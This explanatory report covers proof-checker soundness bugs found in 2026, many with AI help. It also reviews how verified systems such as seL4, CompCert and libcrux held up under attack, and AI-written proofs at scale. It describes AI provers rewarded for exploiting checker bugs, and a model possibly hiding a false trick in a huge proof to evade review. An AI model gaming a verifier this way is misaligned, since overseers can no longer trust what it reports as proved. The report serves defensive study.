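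Today's kernels are much larger than the 300 lines of Python that Tegmark mentions. In *Trusted codebase size*, Dvořák (2025) asked other Lean users how much code they had to trust. One estimated about 20,000 lines for the official kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for independent checkers. Some of this code, such as built-in arithmetic on large numbers, is there for speed, and some handles the data types that users define.

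### Why one bug is enough

Suppose a bug in the checker lets a prover prove that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 40 gives 0 = 40, so writing to position 40 of the buffer is the same as writing to position 0, which is allowed. The prover can then "prove" that the copying routine is safe without its bounds check, and can prove any other statement in the same way. Logicians call a proof of a contradiction like 0 = 1 a proof of False. A bug in a rarely used feature of the checker can therefore undermine guarantees about programs that never use that feature.

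An honest prover is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so finding one doesn't make existing proofs wrong. The danger comes from provers with a reason to cheat, and an AI can have one without malice. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), by two practitioners named Max and Thomas, points out that AI companies have good reason to train models to prove theorems in Lean. If training rewards every proof the checker accepts, it also rewards models for exploiting the checker's bugs.

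### The bugs of 2026

Several of the year's attacks used metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can build definitions and proofs directly. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) used one to place a malformed number in memory. The kernel's comparisons of this number contradicted each other, which allowed a bogus two-step proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, two tools for checking suspicious proofs. SafeVerify's developer released a fix within six hours.

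In March, Tristan Stérin gave Opus 4.6 some expert hints and had it attack several proof checkers. The model found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (an independent Lean checker written in Rust), and one in lean4lean (a Lean checker written in Lean). It found none in Lean's official kernel, which seemed to support the simpler design.

The official kernel had a good record until July, when Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a bug that let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of False accepted. Version 4.32.1 fixed the bug on July 22. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), the metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel. Attackers who could run a metaprogram there already had cruder ways to cheat, so the bug added little to what they could do.

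Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's "disproof" passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda.

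In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes an analysis of what happened by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator. Lean lets users define types that contain one another, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one before checking it. If part of the definition played no role in the data, the conversion dropped it, so the kernel never checked what the user had put there. Nanoda did check that part, but had an unrelated bug in how it handled extracting a field from a record. The proof exploited both bugs by putting something the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept in the part the official kernel didn't check.

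Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in the kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Another Lean developer, Joachim Breitner, suggests that models had become strong enough to find such bugs. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix an hour later.

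They then looked for related problems. The August notes from Lean (2026) list three further soundness bugs and a possible fourth. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more routes to False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's unreleased models. One lay in Lean's runtime, the code that manages memory for the kernel, and two were in the kernel itself:

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel's equality test can fail to recognise that two things are equal. It might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel remembered its successful comparisons and combined them, so its answer about A and C depended on what it had compared before. A hostile proof could get "yes" at one point and "no" at another.
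- **Data inside a proof.** Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must stop users from reading data out of a proof. Otherwise, two proofs of the same statement, one containing 0 and the other 1, would show that 0 = 1. The kernel applied this rule only after deciding whether it was dealing with a statement. When it couldn't decide, it answered "no" and skipped the rule.

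Also in September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a short, false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the flaw to a mismatch between two versions of a Lean function that extracts part of a text, not to a kernel bug. One version is a mathematical definition used in proofs, and the other is compiled code used for speed. Given an enormous starting position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text isn't empty. The firm found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

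### What the safeguards would have caught

The simplest safeguard is to list the axioms a proof uses, which are statements it assumes without proving. Most Lean proofs need at most three standard ones. Lean also has an optional shortcut that accepts the results of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Each use of the shortcut appears in the list as an extra axiom. Listing the axioms therefore exposed the Trail of Bits proof at once. It showed nothing unusual for Hanson's proof, because the kernel had wrongly accepted an ordinary-looking calculation.

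A hostile prover can also cheat without a kernel bug. Lean is so adaptable that a metaprogram can change what the word "theorem" does, or what the symbols in a statement mean. A tool called comparator guards against this. Lean's *Comparator* describes how it works:

1. The receiver writes a file with the theorem to be proved, and the prover supplies a file with the same theorem and a proof.
2. Comparator processes both files in a sandbox, which limits what the code in them can do to the computer.
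3. It exports the results in a plain text format that contains no runnable code.
4. It confirms that both files state the same theorem and that every definition used in the statement is the same.
5. It rejects the proof if it uses any axiom that the receiver hasn't allowed.
6. It sends the exported proof to the official kernel and, if the receiver wishes, to nanoda as well.

The export stopped Hanson's attack. When comparator wrote out the malformed number and read it back, the number became an ordinary one and the proof failed. But comparator still relies on its sandbox and on whichever kernel it uses.

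| Flaw | Would comparator with the official kernel have stopped it? | And with nanoda added? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed number (January) | Yes | Yes |
| Hulin's kernel bug (July) | Yes | Yes |
| Collatz "disproof" (July) | No | Only with an up-to-date nanoda |
| Remembered comparisons (September) | No | Yes |
| Data inside a proof (September) | No | No |
| Mismatch in cutting text (September) | Yes, from the list of axioms | Yes |

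A second kernel helps because a false proof must get past both. The Collatz case shows that an attacker can combine unrelated bugs in a single proof, although that proof needed an outdated version of nanoda. The bug with data inside a proof is more worrying because both kernels had the same flaw. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean did not have that flaw. However, it did have the official kernel's Collatz bug, because the relevant design was copied from that kernel.

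Shared bugs limit how much extra kernels can help. Suppose an AI has a one-in-five chance of finding a usable bug in any one kernel. If the bugs were unrelated, its chance of beating three kernels would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A 5% chance of a bug that all three share would raise the total to almost 6%. More kernels could not bring it below 5% if they all had the same bug.

In February, Breitner's *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) counted five proof checkers on a public site that runs them all on the same tests. By late November, the site listed more than 30, including one in COBOL and one in Fortran. The Fortran checker accepted six of the 97 invalid proofs in the test set. An AI agent wrote another checker, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs.

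AI has made new kernels easy to write, but making them independent is harder. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably has some of the same bugs. Breitner also notes that nobody has clearly specified what a checker should do in unusual cases, so developers often follow the official kernel, and if they follow it closely enough, they will copy its mistakes.

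A stronger remedy is to prove the checker correct. Carneiro and others are doing this for lean4lean. Their proof doesn't yet cover the nested types that caused the Collatz bug, which suggests that the parts of a kernel that are hard to write are also hard to verify. Candle, a checker for a different and simpler logic, already has such a proof. Kumar, who co-wrote Candle, has a new company that uses it, and the Collatz stunt was part of the company's launch. A verified checker still depends on the hardware and on an accurate description of the logic. Somebody also has to check the proof about the checker, and for lean4lean this is done in Lean, though many different kernels can check that proof.

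Developers can also move work out of the kernel. A new Lean tool, lean-inductive-models, translates user-defined types into simpler ones, which leaves less room for kernel bugs. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built from the remembered comparisons. Soundness bugs aren't unique to Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that they have turned up in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

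### Does attacking the kernel make it stronger?

De Moura argues that the kernel becomes stronger because anyone can read its code, try to break it or write a rival kernel. The developers fix every bug found, and each fix protects everyone who updates. In a June presentation, Lean's developers also said that different results from two kernels on the same proof reveal bugs that neither kernel would have caught alone.

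The events after July partly support this. The Collatz disproof led the developers to fix several more bugs within two weeks and to add checks against errors that nobody had exploited. In the July 28 notes from Lean (2026), they also promised to pay for more testing and more independent kernels. By late November, the official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the arena. Some of these tests come from bugs the developers had already fixed, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

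But the same events show that a failed attack is weak evidence that the kernel is sound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a false proof that combines the two kernel bugs from September. The official kernel accepted it as far back as version 4.28.0, five releases before the August one. Lean was releasing a new version about once a month, so the bugs were probably already there when Opus 4.6 found nothing in March. Stronger models found them within six months, much as Mythos Preview had found OpenBSD's old flaws.

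Bug discoveries also did not slow down. People found one bug that could get past comparator with the official kernel in July, one in August and at least two in September. Stronger models and more people looking could explain this even if the kernel was improving. In the long run, finding all the bugs should be easier in a proof checker's kernel than in an operating system, because the kernel is much smaller and developers rarely need to add features to it. For now, a receiver who expects attacks from the strongest models should assume that the official kernel has at least one more bug.

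### A smaller contest

Proofs therefore leave defenders with less code to search for flaws, but they don't end the contest with attackers. A company that relies on patching has to find the flaws in all the software it runs, which can be many millions of lines. If it relies on proofs, its defenders can concentrate on the trusted computing base, which includes the checker's 6,000 to 20,000 lines. They still need AI about as good as the attacker's to search those lines, but everyone who uses the checker can share the result. OpenAI's search in September protected every Lean user who installed the update.

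Defenders also have the advantage that when developers fix a bug in a kernel, users can recheck all their old proofs with the new version, and any that relied on the bug will fail. Patching a server, by contrast, doesn't reveal whether someone has already broken in. However, rechecking comes too late for a receiver who has already run a malicious program.

Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs, but they disagree about how well people would cope with a false proof that gets through. They have bet $256 on whether, by September 2027, an AI-generated Lean proof of an important result will pass comparator and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Max thinks this will happen, because training rewards models for cheating and the models are improving quickly. A model could also hide a small trick in an enormous proof. Anthropic's genuine proof of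 Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, far more than anyone could read closely.

Thomas, who reviews metaprograms for Lean's main mathematics library, thinks experts will catch a false proof that fools the kernel. They can load the exported proof safely and inspect it in many ways, and the trick will probably look odd in at least one of them. For example, Lean rejects the faulty definition in the Collatz disproof if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Everyone who reviewed that disproof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

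But people scrutinize a proof of a famous theorem far more than a proof that comes with a software update. If a computer installs the update as soon as its checker accepts the proof, a false proof has to go undetected for only a few milliseconds.

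## How have verified systems held up under attack?

Nearly every verified system includes code that nobody has proved, and every proof rests on assumptions, so an attacker doesn't have to fool the proof checker to break in. Almost all the known flaws were in the unproved code or the assumptions. In the best-documented cases, which run from a kernel verified in 2009 to a cryptography library in 2026, nobody has confirmed a flaw in running code whose proof a computer had actually checked. But few people have attacked these systems seriously, most of the proved programs are small, and one company's documentation listed proofs that its build system skipped.

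### seL4 and its assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the essentials. It keeps other programs in separate compartments and controls which memory and devices each one can use. Heiser (2026) puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

Its developers have proved three main properties in Isabelle. Functional correctness implies, among other things, that the C code never crashes or overflows a buffer. Integrity means a program can't change data without permission, and confidentiality means it can't learn data without permission. On some processors, an automatic tool also checks that the machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

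These proofs apply only to particular processors and settings. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains them, proved functional correctness for a version with stricter control over processor time, but only on RISC-V processors. In August, it finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists code that the proofs assume is correct, including about 340 lines of assembly on Arm and 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The proofs also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that no device writes directly into the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

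Some of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors, even in verified configurations. The program had to make a page of memory disappear while keeping its permission to use the page, then ask the kernel to clean the cache for that page. This caused a fault inside the kernel, which the proof didn't rule out because it assumes that cache operations work. Every earlier version of seL4 had the flaw. The foundation rated it critical, although systems built with seL4's two standard toolkits don't give their components the permissions an attacker would need.

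A second flaw affected verified Arm configurations. When the kernel switched between programs, it failed to save and restore one processor register, so one program could overwrite another's value there. The proofs assume that this switching is correct. The foundation rated the flaw medium severity because it affected only one register and only programs running at a privileged level.

The worst flaw in that release was in a configuration without proofs. It let someone who controlled both a virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code inside the kernel on x86 processors. Earlier releases fixed other flaws in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one that had let programs crash the kernel on x86 since version 4.0.0. The Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes another that let programs crash the kernel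 on multicore Arm systems.

On the seL4 mailing list (2024), a developer described an earlier cache problem. A program could halt the kernel by asking it to clear the cache for a page that the program could only read, because the kernel allowed the request but the processor rejected it. The developer said an attacker could do nothing more than halt the system.

Anthropic, an AI company, has also examined seL4. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the company for reporting some of the issues fixed in version 17.0.0, which followed an audit of code outside the proofs. The foundation doesn't say whether a model found those issues or whether Anthropic also searched the proved code, so this isn't evidence that an AI tried to break the proved code and failed.

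### A drone and a helicopter

DARPA tested seL4 against human attackers in the 2010s, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, who worked on the programme at DARPA, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). A red team, experts whose job is to attack a system, first took control of an ordinary quadcopter with little difficulty.

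Engineers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of the flight code in a language that rules out memory errors. Later versions ran seL4 on the mission computer. The red team had six weeks and the full source code but could not find a way to break in.

The other test used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its engineers installed seL4 on the mission computer and moved the existing software into compartments. They gave the red team complete control of one compartment, which ran Linux and the camera software. This is more access than most real attackers start with. The team could crash that compartment but couldn't get out of it or disturb the rest of the helicopter. In a later flight demonstration with safety pilots aboard, an attack from the camera compartment also failed.

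Most of the helicopter's software was still ordinary code without a proof. Even so, the small verified kernel, seL4, contained an attack that had already succeeded against a much larger program, which makes the result useful to anyone with old software. The containment worked because the camera compartment had no permission to control the flight. If the engineers had given it that permission by mistake, seL4 would have let the compartment use it.

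DARPA says the programme made such vehicles "inherently secure", but these trials are not enough to show that. Even if a red team of this quality could break into one in three such vehicles, it would still fail against two in a row 44% of the time. The trials also took place years before AI could write exploits.

### A verified compiler under random tests

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. Its test was closer to a controlled experiment, because the same test was run on unverified compilers.

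*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues, describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. Csmith generates only programs with a single correct output, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers.

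CompCert had bugs too, and some made it produce wrong code. They were in its front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at the time. After the developers fixed them, Yang and colleagues tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and couldn't make it produce wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had errors in the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, but they found none in those stages of CompCert, which its proof covers.

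Two other failures came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number stored in an instruction. The compiler produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that number was too large for the instruction's signed 16-bit field. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so the result was an error message and not a faulty program.

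The comparison isn't perfect. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Csmith also avoided some features of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion. Random programs are a weak substitute for an attacker who has read the compiler's source code and is looking for weaknesses.

### Three distributed systems

People who do read the source code have found more. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers share the work and have to keep their data consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. All three systems came with proofs about this consistency.

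Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers stay consistent:

- Eleven were in the unproved code that connects each verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's proof, for example, assumes that the network never delivers a message twice, but its connecting code used a method of sending messages that allows duplicates.
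- Three were in specifications. IronFleet's didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that repeated a payment could have passed.
- Two were in the verification tools. One could make the tool report success when the program that was supposed to check the proof had crashed.

All three were research prototypes whose developers had focused on the proofs, so the connecting code was probably rougher than in a commercial product. But better engineering only reduces the errors at the boundary and doesn't eliminate them. They follow a pattern in which the person writing the proof assumes something about the network or the disk, the person writing the connecting code doesn't know about the assumption, and no tool checks the code against it.

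### An AI agent attacks lean-zip

In a 2026 test, AI both built and attacked verified software. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when another agent, running Anthropic's Claude, attacked it. The author removed the theorems and documentation first, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude started 16 fuzzers, wrote 48 malicious files by hand modelled on old zlib flaws, and used several tools that detect memory errors. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times.

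They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two flaws elsewhere.

The more serious bug was in Lean's C++ runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To hold n bytes, the runtime allocated 24 + n bytes. When n was 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a 23-byte space. This is the same mistake as the faulty check `n + 8 > 24` in the copying routine. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the runtime bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. A commenter on Hacker News said that a Lean developer fixed it quickly.

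The other flaw was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had written any theorems about. The code used the size listed in an archive without checking it. If the listed size was several exabytes, the program tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

Commenters on Hacker News argued about whether either flaw counts against the proof. Some thought the title was misleading because the proved theorems were still true. The author replied that users run the whole program and won't be much comforted to learn that the fault was in the runtime. The proofs about lean-zip's code do remain true, but anyone who opened hostile archives with it was exposed to attack.

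The clean result for the verified code is also weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. The theorem about compressing and decompressing covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker sends files that no normal compressor would produce. Lean's memory safety is the main protection against those files, so a version without any theorems might have avoided memory errors about as well. Nineteen hours of fuzzing is a modest test, given that years of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw.

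### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptography library in Rust, parts of which have proofs. Its maker, Cryspen, is a French company that specialises in verified cryptography. Since June 2026, a spin-off called CE Labs has handled the company's cryptographic engineering. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's quantum-resistant standards.

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda noticed that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two different computers. The cause was a piece of unproved code that stood in for a processor instruction on machines that lack it. Three months later, Nadim Kobeissi, who runs the security consultancy Symbolic Software, began to publish further flaws in libcrux and two related libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes five:

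| Flaw | Library | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No check for an all-zero shared secret | hpke-rs | An attacker who supplies a special public key can predict the encryption keys |
| A message counter with only 32 bits | hpke-rs | After 4.3 billion messages, the counter restarts and the encryption becomes breakable |
| No standard form for ECDSA signatures | libcrux | Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
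| An extra step when creating Ed25519 keys | libcrux | 2^251 possible keys instead of 2^256, which is still far too many to search |
| An ignored error during decryption | libcrux-psq | One malformed message crashes the program |

These mistakes were ordinary. On a busy server sending 1,000 messages a second under one key, the counter would reach its limit in about 50 days. Rust would then stop the program in a test build, but in a normal release build the counter would wrap round to zero. In the last case, the verified decryption code correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it discarded it. A programmer had already written the correct line but left it commented out.

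Kobeissi objected mainly to how Cryspen described its products. The company had advertised "the highest level of assurance", and he accused it of "verification theater", using proofs to look rigorous without being so. He has a commercial interest, since his firm sells security audits, but the flaws were real. Cryspen (2026) credits him in its security notice as the first to report two of them.

A week after the first post, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged several recent bugs, including one of his own, but wrote that nobody had found any in the verified code. He compared libcrux with HACL*, an older verified library he had worked on, whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in its specifications. Users had more often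 found bugs in its unproved C support code, which has 1,800 lines, compared with about 135,000 lines of verified C and assembly.

Kobeissi took the claim about verified code as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. The simplest concerns how ML-KEM expands a number x that it has squeezed into d bits. The standard requires

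(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

Adding half of the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1, decompressing 0 should give 0, but the specification gave 832. A second specification left out a step that converts between two ways of writing a polynomial. The third error was a lemma, a minor theorem used in a larger proof, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

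In both specification cases, the program was correct. With d = 10 and x = 1, the code gives 3 and the specification gives 4, so nobody could have completed a valid proof that they match, and an honest attempt would have exposed the error at once. This undermines part of Kobeissi's argument, the claim by Symbolic Software that even completed proofs would have shown only that the code matched a wrong definition.

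Nobody had made that attempt. Cryspen's build system had a list of modules whose proofs it accepted without checking, partly because checking them was slow, and all three errors affected modules on that list. Yet the company's documentation marked these modules as fully verified. Bhargavan's statement that verified code had no known bugs may be true of code whose proofs a computer had checked, but it was still misleading to customers, who had no easy way to tell which code that was.

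In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) had counted 13 flaws by June. Nine were in unproved code, and one of these had caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. He found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography code, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what they had proved and in whether they ran the proofs automatically after each change.

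Meanwhile, Kobeissi had turned to hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into a form suitable for proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) presents five small programs that show where the translation falls short. Three passed full verification. In one, a line of code sets a bit to 1 and the next tells the verifier to assume that the bit is 0. Every later claim then follows from the contradiction, as with 0 = 1 in a faulty proof checker. Another relies on the mismatch behind the counter flaw, where hax treats overflow as stopping the program but release builds carry on. Kobeissi wrote these examples himself, so they show possible failures rather than ones that had occurred in libcrux. A reviewer could catch the false assumption by searching for the command that introduces it, much as listing the axioms exposes some false proofs in Lean.

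RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reports a later flaw in libcrux, which could accept an invalid ML-DSA signature on some Intel and AMD processors if the attacker had also created the key used to check it. The flaw is hard to classify because RustSec, which collects security notices about Rust libraries, doesn't say whether the faulty function had a proof.

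### Where the flaws lay

| System | Proved code | Specifications, proofs and assumptions | Unproved code and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2024 to July 2026 | None reported | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| HACMS vehicles | None found | None found | Crashes in the compartment the red team controlled |
| CompCert | None found | 2 | Several in the front end |
| Three distributed systems | None found | 3 | 13 |
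| HACL*, 2017 to 2026 | None reported | 2 | More than 2 |
| lean-zip | None found | None found | 2 |
| libcrux and related libraries | None confirmed | 4 | 9 |

The rows for the distributed systems, lean-zip and libcrux come from searches with complete counts. Together they list 31 flaws, 24 in unproved code or tools and seven in specifications or proofs.

The column is empty partly by definition, so it is less impressive than it looks. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, the program can't violate its specification, so any flaw must lie outside what was proved. It is more useful to ask whether verified systems have fewer flaws in total than similar unverified ones.

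We can't answer this by comparing seL4 with much larger programs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an AI run that found 948 ways for a user of a Linux machine to gain higher privileges. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, so that is one such flaw per 42,000 lines. At that density, a kernel of 12,000 lines with no proofs would have a 75% chance of containing no such flaws. The density in Linux's core may be higher, because much of Linux is drivers that few machines use, but small size clearly accounts for part of seL4's short list of flaws.

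CompCert provides better evidence, since it faced the same tests as GCC and LLVM and stopped failing them. We can also compare verified and unverified versions of seL4. Its unverified x86 version let an attacker take over the kernel, while the known flaws in its verified versions allowed only crashes and one corrupted register. This comparison is a little unfair, because the unverified versions tend to include the features that are hardest to get right, such as virtual machines.

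Nobody knows how many serious attempts on verified code have failed, because people seldom publish an attack that found nothing. Companies that sell verification publicise their successes, and critics get attention for breaking supposedly unbreakable code. Most of the searches here were by researchers with a few weeks or months, or by random test generators. HACL* has had the most exposure, because Firefox and Linux use it, but a long record of bug reports isn't the same as a determined attack. AI audits could now provide a better test cheaply. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 1*, used one to confirm seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. Running the same audit on HACL* would show how well its proofs protect it against a capable bug-finder.

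A published list of assumptions helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers, who can use it to decide where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for only the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. On seL4, a similar search can start with the 340 lines of assembly and the 1,200 lines of start-up code.

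## Can AI prove real software secure at scale, and how capable must the prover be?

A defender who relies on proofs must first produce them, which used to take specialists years. In October and November 2026, AI systems wrote proofs about the compiled code of more than a hundred existing libraries and about part of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The programs were small, and most of the proofs cover little more than crashes and memory errors. Still, these results go well beyond what informed observers expected at the start of the year.

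### What proofs used to cost

seL4's developers spent about 20 person-years proving roughly 10,000 lines of code, and longer programs cost more per line. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay from early 2026, puts together the limited evidence. Effort grows in step with the length of the proof, and the length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification. For seL4's components, the specification grew roughly in step with the code. So the cost of a proof should grow with the square of the program's size:

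> person-years = 20 × (lines of code / 10,000)²

A likely reason is that the parts of a program affect one another. If a kernel has 100 operations and 100 conditions that every operation must preserve, the proof has to cover 10,000 combinations. Doubling both numbers raises the total to 40,000.

| Lines of code | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up | With a hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
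| 10,000 (seL4) | 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 40 million (Linux) | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The essay predicted that AI would make proofs three to ten times faster to write over the next few years, and concluded that only projects well under 500,000 lines were realistic. Even with a tenfold speed-up, 40 people would need five years to verify 100,000 lines. Because proof effort grows with the square of code size, a hundredfold speed-up would allow only ten times as much code to be verified with the same effort.

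The formula is based on a single project, as acknowledged in the essay, but people who build proof tools were also worried about size. In Necula and Lee's scheme, a generator turns a program into a logical formula for someone to prove. According to a June presentation from Lean (2026), this method "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Four months later, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published a much larger experiment, in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

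The study avoided writing a new specification for each library by reusing tests. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each has at least one harness, a short program that passes generated data to the library. A harness for the copying routine might look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    receive(size, data);
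    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls the harness with one input after another. Claude had to prove a statement about every possible run:

> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 fuzz-test harnesses cannot crash. The number of possible inputs to each harness has more than 150 million digits.

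Some harnesses test for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress data, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, notes that proving this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data. The developers of lean-zip proved a similar property, but they had to state it themselves.

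According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proof for a program of about 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. The trusted computing base includes the harness, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq.

A harness can also be a weak specification, because it calls the library in only one way. In the example above, `size` is always the true length of the data, so the bounds-checked copying routine passes and a prover could prove it safe. On the real server, the stranger announces the length and can still read somebody else's data by sending fewer bytes than announced. The harness never tests that case, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Pre-QED* doubts that fuzz harnesses are a good fit for verification at all.

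The proofs also cover only programs that are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and include their own copy of every library they use. OpenNET lists faults from multithreading, libraries loaded at run time and misbehaving hardware among the remaining risks.

### Bugs that came out while proving

Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. These fixes help everyone who installs them, including people who never run verified software.

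Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) reports on proofs in Rocq about software that runs a blockchain. The strongest models often missed bugs when asked to review the code, but found them when asked to prove it correct. In Anthropic's test on old logic bugs, proof attempts also exposed more than review did. A prover has to give a reason why each line is safe, including harmless-looking lines that a reviewer can read past.

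The most detailed account is Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, is too large for anyone to have specified fully, and the manual leaves out many odd cases. The pair had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 work through it one function at a time:

1. An agent rewrites the C function in Lean, line by line.
2. It runs the copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and compares the results.
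3. It proves theorems about the copy.
4. A second agent, which didn't write any of this, decides whether to accept it.

By November 9, the agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines of Lean. The work produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The theorems are about the Lean copies, and only tests connect those copies to the C code. The tests would probably miss a copying mistake that appears on one input in a billion, so these proofs protect Python's users less directly than proofs about machine code would.

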